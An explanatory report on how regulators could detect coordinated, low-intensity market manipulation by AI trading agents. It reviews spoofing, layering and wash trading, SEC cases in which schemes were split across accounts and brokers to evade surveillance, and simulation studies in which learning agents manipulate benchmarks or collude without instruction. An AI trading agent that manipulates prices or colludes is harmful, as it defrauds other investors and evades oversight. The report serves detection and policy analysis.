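# Detecting distributed, low-intensity market manipulation by coordinated AI agents

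## Orders, manipulation and who watches the market

Market manipulation is trading or placing orders in a way that gives others a false picture of supply, demand or price. In the textbook case, one trader's orders stand out because they are very large or are cancelled very quickly. A manipulator can also split a scheme into many small orders from many accounts, so that no single account looks abusive. People have tried this without AI. In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, accused Aleksandr Milrud of directing a network of traders abroad. AI trading agents, meaning software that chooses and sends orders to achieve a goal, could replace such traders. They would also make it harder to assign blame, because an agent may arrive at a manipulative strategy that nobody asked for.

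### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A small one might look like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $20.04 | | 600 |
| $20.03 | | 500 |
| $20.02 | | 300 |
| $20.00 | 300 | |
| $19.99 | 500 | |
| $19.98 | 600 | |

Suppose the highest price any buyer will pay for a stock is $20.00 (the best bid) and the lowest any seller will take is $20.02 (the best ask). Nothing trades until someone accepts a price on the other side. A buyer who wants 400 shares at once gets 300 at $20.02, which is all that is offered at that price, and 100 at $20.03, which becomes the new best ask. The midpoint between bid and ask, a common measure of the current price, rises from $20.01 to $20.015.

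Real purchases push a price up by using up the cheapest offers. Orders that have not traded can also move the price, because traders and their programs compare the quantities waiting on each side. One simple measure is the imbalance, (B − S) / (B + S), where B is the number of shares buyers want and S is the number sellers offer. In the table both are 1,400, so the imbalance is zero. A positive number suggests that buyers are more eager than sellers and that the price may rise.

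### The basic forms of manipulation

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to influence other traders. Suppose a trader wants to sell 300 shares for more than the best bid of $20.00. He offers them at $20.01, then enters a buy order for 2,000 shares at $19.99 that he does not want filled. The book now shows 3,400 shares on the buying side and 1,700 on the selling side, an imbalance of one third. Other traders take this for demand and hurry to buy at $20.01. Once his 300 shares have sold, he cancels the buy order. He has made $3 more than he would have by selling at the bid, so spoofing pays only at a larger scale or with much repetition. Traders lawfully cancel most of the orders they send to modern exchanges as prices change, so a cancellation is not in itself a sign of abuse. The spoofer differs in that he already intends to cancel when he enters the order.

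Layering does the same thing at several prices at once. Instead of 2,000 shares at $19.99, the trader might enter 500 at each of $19.99, $19.98, $19.97 and $19.96, which looks more like orders from several buyers.

In a wash trade, the same person is in effect both buyer and seller. If one of her accounts sells 200 shares to another at $20.01, the public record shows a trade of 200 shares at that price, though she owns the same number of shares as before. This misleads anyone who reads volume as a sign of interest in the stock.

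Open-market manipulation uses real trades at market prices. For example, a fund might be due a payment if a stock closes above $20.02. In the last minute of the day, it buys 800 shares, taking everything on offer at $20.02 and $20.03. It cancels no orders, pays for the shares and bears the risk of owning them. A pension fund that needed 800 shares before the close would produce the same trading record. Because the two differ mainly in intent, open-market manipulation is the hardest form to recognise from trading data.

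### The chain of watchers

A retail investor's order passes through several firms, and the broker is the one that knows who the investor is. It holds the customer's name and bank details and sees every order the customer places through it, but not what the same person does at other brokers. US rules require brokers to check orders before they reach the market, supervise trading, and file a confidential report with the Treasury when they suspect a crime. The broker sends the order to an exchange or, for many small US orders, to a wholesale dealer that fills it off the exchange. It also sends a record of the order to a central audit trail.

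An exchange sees all the orders in its own book, but it deals with brokers, not their customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulator that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, does most of the wider surveillance of US stocks. It combines records from brokers and exchanges and uses software to search them for suspicious patterns. FINRA can fine or expel a broker and bar the broker's staff, but it has no such power over ordinary customers. When it suspects a customer, it refers the matter to the SEC.

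The SEC can demand bank records, messages and computer code, and it can sue. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar role for futures, and only the Department of Justice can bring federal criminal charges. In the European Union, brokers and trading venues report suspicious orders directly to a national regulator, such as the AFM in the Netherlands.

Brokers know the most about their customers, while FINRA and the SEC see the most of the market. Both brokers and regulators can miss a scheme spread over ten brokers. Each broker knows its own customers but sees perhaps a tenth of the orders. FINRA can see all of the orders, but it has no reason to ask whose they are until it notices that they are related.

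### One hundred accounts, three variants

A scheme is distributed when its orders come from many accounts. It is low-intensity when each order, and each account's share of trading, is small compared with ordinary activity in the stock. Small orders can still add up, since a hundred small purchases within a minute can move a price as far as one large purchase. Accounts are coordinated when their orders depend on one another, or on a common source, more than public news and prices would explain. That source may be a person giving instructions, messages between agents, or just the same software reacting in the same way. A scheme is deniable when whoever gains from it can offer a believable innocent explanation, either for each order or for their own part in the scheme.

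Suppose AI agents run 100 retail-size accounts, ten at each of ten brokers, and trade a stock that has a daily volume of a million shares and a price of about $20. Together the accounts make up 1% of the day's volume, or 10,000 shares. Each account trades about 100 shares, worth $2,000, which is 0.01% of the volume. Each broker sees 1,000 shares, or 0.1%. Volume counts only completed trades, so these figures exclude any orders that the agents place and cancel. If every account entered a buy order for 20 shares, the order book above would gain the same 2,000 shares that the spoofer showed with one conspicuous order.

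The same orders can result from three cases that differ in who deployed the agents and what they asked for. In the instructed case, one operator (the person or firm that deploys an agent and sets its goal) tells the agents to move the price. In the profit-goal case, one operator asks only for profit, and the agents find the scheme because it is profitable. In the separate-owners case, 100 unconnected people use the same agent product, and the agents' trading becomes coordinated without anyone directing it.

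The Dutch regulator, the AFM, has warned of something close to the separate-owners case. In *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), it said that self-learning trading systems can produce patterns resembling coordination even when the parties neither consulted each other nor intended it. It reasoned that many models use the same data and pursue the same objectives, and can mirror and reinforce each other's price movements. In simulation studies, learning programs in artificial markets have also reached tacit collusion, which is coordination that raises joint profit without agreement or messages. The AFM added that an outsider could in theory start hundreds of algorithms trading within seconds by planting one well-placed fake report, without any misleading order. The wrongdoer would then be whoever planted the report, not the owners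 of the accounts.

The three variants may look alike because an order record holds the account, time, price, size and any cancellation, but not the instruction the operator typed. If the orders are the same, software that searches only orders will raise the same alerts for all three, or none. Other evidence could still distinguish some of them. For example, one operator's accounts may share a funding source or an IP address, which is unlikely among 100 strangers.

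Liability depends largely on facts that the orders don't show, such as the trader's state of mind. US securities fraud law requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. If an operator told the agents to manipulate the market, the operator has scienter, and the difficulty is proving it. If the operator only gave the agents a profit goal, the operator can truthfully say they never asked for manipulation, and a court would have to decide whether they were reckless about what the agents might do. If the agents have separate owners, there may be no one with scienter, because each owner traded 100 shares and knew nothing of the other 99 accounts. That leaves the developer of the agent product, whose legal position is unsettled.

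### How far AI agents trade in 2026

Automated trading is decades old, but older programs mostly carry out strategies that people wrote. In 2026, retail brokers began to allow agents that can choose the trades. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began its rollout on 31 March, Robinhood followed on 27 May, Coinbase introduced a cryptocurrency tool on 11 June, and SoFi launched its version late that month.

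Robinhood is the clearest example. In May, it let customers connect an outside agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to other software (Robinhood, 2026). The agent works in a separate account, can use only the money deposited there, and could at first trade only shares. In late September, the company offered agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions in plain English, including standing instructions that run every morning or through the night. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and can choose to require their approval before each trade.

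The sums are still small. Roberts reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September. A month later, Robinhood's chief executive told investors on an earnings call that those accounts held over $250 million (a Chinese transcript is in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026)). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. These figures suggest an average balance below $2,000, which makes the accounts in the running example ordinary in size. Roberts also reported nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be around 200 a day for every account, so the figure probably includes requests such as price checks as well as completed trades.

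When agents have separate owners, their similarity may matter more than the number of accounts. The demonstration that Roberts saw offered three models, and Robinhood is offering one of them, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year, which will probably lead many customers to choose it. Those customers will give their agents different instructions, which should make the agents less similar, but the launch figures can't show by how much.

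Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders. But it has also promised that if a trade looks off, its support team can review exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. If the company keeps such a record, it could be the best single piece of evidence for distinguishing the instructed case from the profit-goal case.

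Seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), addressed the disclaimer in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June. Among their 13 questions, they asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties. They also asked how the SEC had analyzed whether particular models can comply with securities law, including the rules on manipulation, and whether it had evaluated the risk that agents "trained on similar data or optimized toward similar objectives" could contribute to herding or manipulation. That risk is close to the separate-owners case. Answers were due by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*,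 had found no public reply by 13 August. Robinhood's view, as Roberts relayed it, is that hosting agents is not financial advice and that acting on their suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend.

Professional investors use AI widely but give it limited freedom. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026 and found that 55% used AI in the investment process of at least one strategy, according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI*. Most used it to speed up existing work or as a "co-pilot", and few let it make decisions. By November, nearly half of the firms in a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, had generative AI in production, though its autonomy was still limited. Institutional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say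 their human counterparts*, that they expected to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. According to WatersTechnology's industry write-up *Adoption with caution*, the consensus is that fully autonomous behaviour is "nowhere near production-ready".

Some firms are moving closer to letting AI send orders. The CFA Institute cites AlphaGPT, a system at the hedge fund manager Man Group that generates, codes and backtests trading ideas by itself but does not send orders. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a senior markets executive raises the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager. Traders also have an obvious interest in believing that they won't be replaced soon. All of this evidence comes from established firms with compliance departments, so it is a poor guide to what someone trying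 to manipulate a stock would do.

Neither Foster and Sherman nor the AFM cited an enforcement case against a coordinated group of AI agents, and both described the danger as a possibility. Such a case may still exist, since Public's rollout was less than three months old when the lawmakers wrote, and regulators often investigate in private for a year or more before filing.

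## What past schemes spread over many accounts show

Since 2015, US authorities have sued or charged people for spreading manipulation over many accounts. The court papers usually describe how the trader divided up the orders, but less often what led to the scheme's detection. Many of the details below are allegations. Several defendants settled, some pleaded guilty, and a jury decided one of the largest cases.

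### Pennies at a time

The SEC (2015) alleged that from at least January 2013 Aleksandr Milrud managed several groups of online traders, mostly in China and Korea, and left the trading to them. According to the complaint, he gave them accounts and software with shortcut keys that placed or cancelled many orders at once, and took a share of what they earned. He could watch their computers remotely and expelled traders who ignored his rules.

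Milrud's rules kept every trade small. He told his traders to use heavily traded stocks, generally those with a daily volume of at least a million shares, to make only a few trades a day in any one of them, and not to move a price by more than a few pennies. Each trader had at least two accounts. Traders used one for what Milrud called "the dirty work", which was placing decoy orders that they intended to cancel. They used the other, "clean" account to buy and sell at the prices that the decoys had shifted. Milrud arranged for the two accounts to be at different clearing firms, which settle trades for brokers, so neither firm held both halves of the scheme.

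One example in the complaint gives an idea of the sums. On 29 August 2014, a trader entered many small decoy sell orders in the New York-listed shares of a foreign firm, which the SEC called Company B. The clean account bought 2,531 shares at $22.81. The trader then switched to decoy buy orders, and the clean account sold all the shares at an average of $22.834. The cycle took 64 seconds and made 2.4 cents a share:

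2,531 × $0.024 ≈ $61

Milrud said that one of his groups made about $1 million a month. At $61 per cycle, the group would need more than 16,000 cycles a month, or nearly 800 every trading day. A trader who repeated the 64-second cycle without a break could complete about 365 a day, so a few dozen traders could plausibly reach the total. But Milrud was trying to win over a broker, so he had reason to exaggerate. He pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case, received five years' probation and forfeited $285,000, according to the SEC (2022). The forfeiture isn't a measure of what the traders earned, since Milrud took only part of the profits.

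The same arithmetic limits what the 100 accounts in the running example could earn. If they split their 10,000 shares a day evenly between buying and selling, they would resell 5,000 shares. At a gain of 2.4 cents a share, they would make $120 a day before fees, or $1.20 per account. To make $1 million a month, they would have to do this in about 400 stocks every day. A scheme that stays small in each stock therefore has to cover many stocks or run for a long time to be worthwhile, and both leave more records for an investigator to compare.

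The decisive evidence against Milrud came from the owner of an offshore brokerage, whom he approached in January 2013 about opening an account. The owner was cooperating with law enforcement, according to the Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Charged in First Federal Securities Fraud Prosecution Involving ‘Layering’*, and recorded a series of calls and meetings. At a meeting in August 2014, Milrud logged in to his trading system on a laptop that the FBI had supplied. Software recorded the activity and keystrokes while he explained to the owner the orders his traders were placing and cancelling. He said that without his explanation, it would all look like regular trading.

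No trades went through that brokerage, so its surveillance could not have found anything. The recordings were valuable because in them Milrud both explained what the orders were for and said that he controlled the people placing them. The SEC later thanked FINRA for its assistance, so market surveillance may also have played a part.

### A scheme that regulators saw for years

Avalon FA, a day-trading firm based in Kiev, also used traders in Asia and Eastern Europe, but they worked through sub-accounts of a single master account at Lek Securities, a New York broker. The SEC (2017) alleged that they carried out hundreds of thousands of instances of layering between December 2010 and September 2016, for gross profits of more than $21 million. That is about $100 or less per instance. In one instance, a trader entered 67 sell orders of 100 shares each within 17 seconds, and only one of them traded.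 The trader then bought 1,200 shares at about ten cents below the best offer price before the decoy orders.

Another group at Avalon used real trades. It bought or sold a stock at a loss to move the price of options on that stock, and made more on the options than it had lost. On 3 October 2014, for example, it bought 32,549 shares of the footwear company Deckers in under nine minutes, about 70% of all trading in the stock during that time. As the share price rose, put options (contracts that give the right to sell at a set price) became cheaper, and the group bought them in bulk. It later sold both the shares and the options. The SEC calculated a loss of $29,707 on the shares and a profit of $54,640 on the options. Anyone who looked only at the share trades would have seen a customer losing money, and would have needed to see the options trades as well to recognize the motive.

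Unlike in Milrud's case, surveillance detected the suspicious trading. In July 2012, another broker told Lek that FINRA had identified potentially manipulative orders from the firm, and FINRA contacted Lek itself that September. In July 2013, the exchange operator Bats reported 1,700 instances of layering in two days. Lek responded by sending Avalon's orders to other exchanges. That November, the Direct Edge exchange warned that Avalon also seemed to be placing related trades through other brokers. From March to September 2016, FINRA told Lek every month that it still saw substantial layering.

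Regulators noticed the layering within 19 months of its start, but it went on for more than four years after that. A broker's knowledge of its customers is of little use if the broker doesn't want to act on it, and Lek had a financial reason to put up with the warnings, since Avalon brought it more revenue than any other customer. In February 2013, Lek introduced a control that blocked further orders when the number of buy and sell orders in an account differed by ten. Avalon complained, and within two weeks Lek had raised the limit to 100.

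The SEC had direct written evidence of Avalon's purpose, in addition to the orders themselves. Nathan Fayyer, the firm's named owner, told a prospective recruit by email that he was "one of the very few places that still allow layering". He also charged traders more for layering. The leader of one trading group had written to Lek's chief executive, Sam Lek, that his traders would place hundreds of orders to push a price and then cancel them. At trial, an expert's numerical test for layering supplemented this evidence. In November 2019, a jury found Avalon, Fayyer and his undisclosed partner Sergey Pustelnik liable on all counts, and the SEC (2019) put the illegal profit at more than $25 million. Lek Securities and Sam Lek had settled the month before. They admitted that Avalon's trading broke the law and paid penalties of $1 million and $420,000 respectively (SEC, 2019). Sam Lek also accepted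 an industry bar, with the right to reapply after ten years.

### One trader at many brokers

James O'Brien, a former broker in New Jersey, traded alone through 18 accounts at 14 brokers, all in his own name or his wife's. The SEC (2021) counted about 18,000 occasions between September 2015 and October 2020 when he coordinated trades in the same stock across two or more accounts. He placed small orders in a "helper" account to move the price and larger ones in a "winner" account at a different broker to profit from the move. He did this in at least 2,119 stocks and lost money about a quarter of the time. His net gain was about $5.8 million, or roughly $320 per occasion, on purchases of $10.4 billion.

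On 29 September 2016, O'Brien carried out the scheme in 37 seconds in the shares of Silicon Laboratories. He used the helper account to enter eight sell orders of 100 shares each at falling or unchanged prices, from $57.55 to $57.01. Meanwhile, he bought 8,100 shares in the winner account at an average of $57.07. He then entered a series of small buy orders from the helper account and sold all the winner account's shares at $57.76. The winner account made $5,591 and the helper account lost $133, for a net profit of $5,458.

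His accounts made up 84% of the trading in Silicon Laboratories during that half-minute. The accounts in the running example make up only 1% of a day's volume, but they could also dominate trading during the brief period when it affects the price. A stock that trades a million shares over a 6½-hour day averages about 1,300 per half-minute. If each of the 100 accounts bought 20 shares in the same half-minute, they would add 2,000 shares and account for about 60% of the total.

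Each broker could see only its own part of O'Brien's trading, but several still sent him warnings. In March 2016, the broker that held a helper account told him it had seen layering there: seven buy orders resting in the book, a completed sale, and then the cancellation of every remaining buy order at once. The broker did not know that the main trades were elsewhere. Three years later, another broker asked him whether he coordinated his trading with other accounts or individuals. He eventually answered that he did not coordinate with other individuals, which left out his own accounts. When brokers closed his accounts, he opened new ones, in one case the next day.

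The SEC did not say in its complaint what first drew its attention. It subpoenaed O'Brien in May 2018, but he kept trading the same way for more than two years. When he finally testified, he invoked his right against self-incrimination. Judge Denise Cote, who decided what he should pay, wrote that he had disregarded his brokers' warnings and "obfuscated their attempts to understand his trading methods", as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. An appeals court upheld an award of more than $15 million against him, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC $15 Million Market Manipulation Award Against Trader Upheld* (2024).

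The case of Frank Cerisano, a Las Vegas trader, comes close to a before-and-after test of how much such splitting helps. According to the SEC (2026), he began by spoofing through a single account. The broker spotted the spoofing on 23 February 2021 and sent him an email describing it the next day. It caught him twice more within five weeks and then closed the account. Cerisano then traded in a similar way through eight accounts at other brokers, usually placing the decoy orders and the profitable trades at different firms. This lasted until April 2025 and earned him about $1.1 million.

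One broker noticed the undivided version within a day, while the divided one ran for nearly four years. The SEC attributes the difference to no broker being able to see both sides. The other brokers may also have had weaker surveillance, but at least one became suspicious. In October 2024, it questioned his trading and barred him from trading outside regular hours. Like O'Brien's warnings, this shows that half of a scheme can look wrong by itself, even though splitting orders between brokers makes alerts less likely.

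O'Brien's accounts were all in one of two names, so anyone with a reason to ask all 14 brokers for their customer records could have linked the accounts in minutes.

### Accounts in other people's names

Harsh Patel, a full-time day trader in Puerto Rico, made account names less useful for detection by trading through accounts in other people's names. The SEC (2026) sued him in April 2026 over a scheme that ran from at least May 2021 to January 2024 and used at least ten accounts at three brokers. He first traded in his own name and his company's. After brokers restricted those accounts, he used three that he had opened in an estranged relative's name without the relative's knowledge, and later two that belonged to a friend, who agreed to it.

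Patel chose thinly traded stocks, in which a few purchases can move the price a long way. The SEC alleged that he often bought in rapid bursts of small orders to suggest widespread demand, supported the price with decoys, and then sold in a few large orders. In one example from May 2021, he bought heavily in the aircraft-leasing company AeroCentury for 11 minutes. The price rose by about 16%, and he sold all his shares within ten seconds for a profit of $19,456. His trades made up about half of the market's volume during this period. The profit was over 300 times what Milrud's trader made on Company B, but the trading was far more conspicuous. The SEC alleged that Patel made more than $5 million in total from over 400 securities.

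Brokers repeatedly noticed Patel's trading. In May 2021, a representative told him on a recorded call how his orders were inflating prices. Trading in the relative's accounts set off the same kind of warnings as his own had. Patel answered some of these warnings while posing as the relative, and later listened in on calls and supplied the relative's answers. His efforts to hide left behind text messages with instructions for a call and a record of about $847,000 moving from the relative's accounts to the friend's. Neither would show up in trading data, but both tie the accounts to Patel.

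Artur Khachatryan, a medical student and later a hospital resident, went through a similar series of accounts on a smaller scale. The SEC (2025) alleged that he made $373,885 by spoofing in his own accounts and those of friends and relatives. Between February and May 2022, one broker restricted five of these accounts in turn, including his own. Switching accounts didn't protect him for long because he ran the whole pattern inside each one, where the broker could see it. In 2021, he had told a broker in writing that he understood that placing orders with the intent to cancel them was manipulation. He and Cerisano both settled (SEC, *Artur Khachatryan*, 2025; *Frank M. Cerisano Jr*, 2026).

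In the largest stock case of this kind, the SEC obtained an emergency asset freeze in October 2019 against 18 traders, most of them in China, who had allegedly manipulated more than 3,000 thinly traded securities through multiple accounts (SEC, 2019). It later won judgments of over $73.5 million against 16 of them and put the illegal profits at more than $35 million (SEC, 2022), or about $12,000 per security over roughly four years. *The SEC and Data Analytics*, on the legal blog SEC Actions, presented the case as a product of the agency's data analysis. If that is right, it is the best example among these cases of a regulator finding a large, coordinated scheme from records rather than from a witness. Because the profit per security was small, a large total required trading in thousands of securities, which gave analysts thousands of chances to see the same accounts together.

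### Wash trading for hire

In some cryptocurrency cases, software placed the orders, following a plan that people had written. In October 2024, prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies, including four "market makers". Market makers normally earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, which makes trading easier for others, but these firms allegedly sold fake trading volume to the companies behind various digital tokens. Authorities shut down bots responsible for millions of dollars of wash trades in about 60 cryptocurrencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*.

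The wash trades passed through many wallets, the crypto equivalent of accounts. According to the SEC (2024), a salesman for one of the firms, CLS Global, said that the firm could use "up to a thousand or something" and that buying and selling from many wallets would make the trading look organic. CLS's fee for the job that led to the charges was $4,000 a month. In less than four weeks, the firm produced over half a million dollars of volume, 98% of all trading in the token.

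The FBI had created the token, NexFundAI, and its supposed promoters were talking to CLS as part of an undercover investigation. The authorities didn't need to work out who controlled the wallets or what the trades were for, because they had ordered the trades themselves and the salesman had described the service to them as wash trading. MyTrade, another of the firms, gave clients a dashboard where they could set how much wash trading they wanted each day.

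One episode in the Boston cases is unusually close to the instructed case in the running example, except that people did the trading. In July 2021, executives of the token company Saitama allegedly coordinated a series of small purchases from multiple wallets. One of them, Russell Armand, wrote on the messaging service Telegram that the aim was to "create an illusion of massive buys and new holders". Each purchase was real and small, and they gave a false picture only in combination. Armand has pleaded guilty to market manipulation. An operator's typed instruction to a group of agents would be the same sort of evidence as his message.

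Undercover operations have continued to produce cases. In March 2026, authorities in California announced indictments against ten executives and employees of four firms, according to the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026). The FBI had again created tokens for the undercover operation. Two of the ten, both from the firm Gotbit, had by then pleaded guilty and been sentenced. Gotbit had also pleaded guilty, in Boston, and received five years' probation. In July 2026, the SEC filed a proposed settlement of its claims against Gotbit, after dropping its claims against one of the company's directors, according to the SEC's *Gotbit Consulting LLC a/k/a Gotbit Hedge Fund and Fedor Kedrov* (2026). CLS Global consented to a final judgment in 2025, as the SEC announced in *CLS Global FZC LLC* (2025).

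### How long cases take

The SEC still brings cases against individual traders who spread manipulation over several accounts, with at least three filed between December 2025 and August 2026, against Khachatryan, Patel and Cerisano. Some of the sums are fairly small, such as Khachatryan's $374,000 over two years. If the scheme in the running example stayed at $120 a day in one stock, it would come to about $30,000 a year, well below the amount in any of these cases.

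But the agency is slow. It sued Cerisano 16 months after his alleged spoofing ended, Khachatryan after 22 months and Patel after about 27. Counting from the start of each scheme, it took between four and just over five years. O'Brien's case took six years from his first coordinated trades to the complaint, and another two and a half to the appeal ruling. Each of these cases centred on one person, who could be questioned and whose brokers had written warnings on file. Foreign defendants add delays. Singapore arrested three of the crypto executives in October 2025 at the United States' request, and they first appeared in an American court almost six months later.

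The time between a scheme's start and the complaint matters more when software does the trading. An investigator who begins three years later can still question a human trader. To investigate an AI agent, they may need the version of the model that was running at the time, its instructions and its logs, which survive only if someone has kept them.

### What the caught cases have in common

| Case | Accounts | Duration | What exposed it | Proof of intent |
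|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milrud | At least two per trader | January 2013 to January 2015 | A cooperating broker | His own recorded explanations |
| Avalon and Lek | Many sub-accounts at one broker | December 2010 to September 2016 | Alerts from FINRA and exchanges | Emails and special fees for layering |
| O'Brien | 18 at 14 brokers | September 2015 to October 2020 | Brokers warned him; the SEC's starting point is not public | Order patterns, ignored warnings, evasive answers |
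| Cerisano | Eight, after a broker closed an earlier one | May 2021 to April 2025 | A broker caught the single-account version; the SEC's starting point is not public | Earlier warnings, then a switch to split trading |
| Patel | At least ten at three brokers | May 2021 to January 2024 | Brokers warned him; the SEC's starting point is not public | Ignored warnings, impersonation, scripted answers |
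| CLS Global | "Up to a thousand" wallets on offer | August to September 2024, for the FBI's token | An undercover client | Sales talks with undercover agents |

In every row, the proof of intent includes something that a person said, wrote or was told, though order patterns also helped in several cases. Milrud exposed himself because he needed a new broker, and the crypto firms exposed themselves because they needed paying clients. Avalon had to recruit traders, and its offers to them became evidence. An operator with 100 AI agents would not need to recruit traders, so there would be fewer witnesses. The operator would still have to open accounts, move money and give instructions. If the operator instructed the agents to manipulate the market, those instructions could be as damning as Fayyer's emails.

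None of these cases resembles the other two variants, because everyone in the table either knew what the orders were meant to do or had received warnings about them. In the profit-goal case, there might be no message showing such knowledge, though a broker's warning that the operator ignored could serve as similar evidence, as it did against O'Brien. In the separate-owners case, 100 strangers would each have to receive a warning, and each broker would first have to notice something wrong in an account that had traded 100 shares.

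The record also contains only people whom the authorities caught, so we can't use it to work out what share of schemes they find, or whether the ones they miss are smaller, better hidden or in places where few people look. Milrud claimed to control about 60% of the China-based traders who engaged in layering. If he was right, many others were layering outside his network, but he was not a neutral source. In cryptocurrency, there is probably far more manipulation than the cases cover. Independent analysts have estimated that half or more of trading is inflated, particularly on offshore exchanges, according to Fortune (2024), while the bots that the authorities shut down in the Boston cases covered about 60 tokens.

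The missing cases also make the caught ones harder to interpret. Brokers' warnings appear in most of the stock cases. This may mean that brokers usually notice such trading, or equally that the SEC prefers cases with a warning on file because a warning makes intent easier to prove. A trader who set off no alerts and never explained the scheme to anyone would be missing from the table, both because brokers hadn't noticed the trading and because intent would be harder to prove.

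## How trading agents learn to manipulate and to act together

Unlike the people in these court cases, an AI agent can learn to place manipulative orders without knowing what they are for. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually favours those that brought the highest rewards. If manipulation is profitable and the reward doesn't penalise it, the program may learn to manipulate. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from simulated markets, where researchers choose the reward and can watch which strategy develops.

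### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an interest rate or an average price, that contracts use to calculate payments. In a 2021 draft on algorithms and manipulation law, Barr and colleagues described an experiment with a reinforcement learner that held positions tied to a benchmark and was rewarded only for profit. It learned to make losing trades that moved the benchmark, because the positions tied to it then gained more than the trades lost.

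The order book in the first section shows how this can pay. Suppose the benchmark is the average price of all trades in the last minute of the day, and nobody else trades in that minute. An agent buys the 800 shares on offer at $20.02 and $20.03 for $16,021. This sets the benchmark at about $20.026, compared with a midpoint of $20.01 a minute earlier. The agent then sells the shares to the waiting buyers at $20.00 and $19.99 for $15,995, a loss of $26. If it also holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 10,000 shares, it gains about $160 on that contract.

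A learning agent can find this strategy without any concept of manipulation. It tries many sequences of trades, and one that loses $26 and gains $160 scores better than doing nothing. Avalon's traders knowingly did much the same with Deckers shares and options. In the profit-goal case, the operator might have chosen only the agent's positions and where it could trade.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* examined who gains and who loses from manipulation. Its simulated market had one manipulator, with outside holdings that depended on the benchmark, and many background traders with no stake in it. Manipulation reduced the traders' combined gains from trading, but the manipulator's profit on the benchmark more than offset this loss. The extra money presumably came from people outside the market who held the other side of the benchmark contracts and could lose without ever having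 traded with the manipulator.

### What later experiments found

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, left out the benchmark, so that an agent could profit only from its own effect on the price. The agent traded for 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares. The price moved at random, except that each order also shifted it by

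θ × v^0.1

where v is the size of the order and θ is a small constant. With such a low exponent, the size of an order hardly matters. Ten purchases of one unit each raise the price by 10θ, while a single sale of ten units lowers it by only about 1.26θ. A trader who buys gradually and sells quickly can therefore make a profit, provided that trading in bulk does not cost too much. Patel's alleged bursts of small purchases, followed by a few large sales, had a similar shape.

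The researchers compared the learner with a conventional method that knew the correct equation for the price but had to estimate its constants from the same amount of data. At low volatility, the conventional method did better. At intermediate volatility, the learner found profitable round trips and beat it. At high volatility, neither could find a profitable strategy, because random price movements obscured the effect of the trades.

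The price had no trend and this agent had no information about the asset, so only manipulation could earn a profit on average. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to manipulate from limited data, but not that it would choose to when legitimate trading could make money too. The exponent of 0.1 also makes round trips unusually profitable.

According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues included spoofing in the agent's list of possible actions, so the agent learned only when to use it. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), the manipulation rule instead emerged from the learning process. As the title indicates, this depended on how strongly orders of different sizes moved the price. Agents can therefore learn to manipulate in one simulated market but not in another.

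*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of agents on about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. It gave one kind, which it called a "manipulator", a bonus each time the agent changed its position. The study is less relevant here than that name suggests, because the agent's orders could not move the price and it trained apart from the other agents, so it could not manipulate the market or coordinate with anyone. It had the fewest hours with losses above 2%, but its bad spells lasted longest. These results come from one training run per setup and from reading charts by eye.

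They suggest that if larger tests confirm this, surveillance should prioritize abnormal turnover. That might catch an agent rewarded for turnover, such as a wash-trading bot, but an agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to trade more than its strategy requires.

### One operator behind many accounts

A hundred accounts can act together because one operator controls them. In the instructed case, a single program can draw up a plan and give each account a small part of it, much as Milrud gave rules to his traders. This doesn't require any learning, or even a separate agent for each account.

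When the agents' goal is profit, a lot depends on whose profit counts. If the operator rewards the agents for their combined profit, a trade that loses money in one account but earns more in another raises the reward. O'Brien's helper accounts served his winner accounts in this way. If each agent's reward covers only its own account, the helper's agent will learn to stop making such trades, unless it gets something in return. The operator's code would show whether the operator had rewarded the agents for sacrificing one account for another.

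### Agents that exchange messages

Agents with separate rewards can still coordinate if they can communicate. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested this with agents built on large language models. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots over 30 rounds, with a limit of one lot per agent per round. Each lot was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers, so the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. They told the agents to make as much profit as possible.

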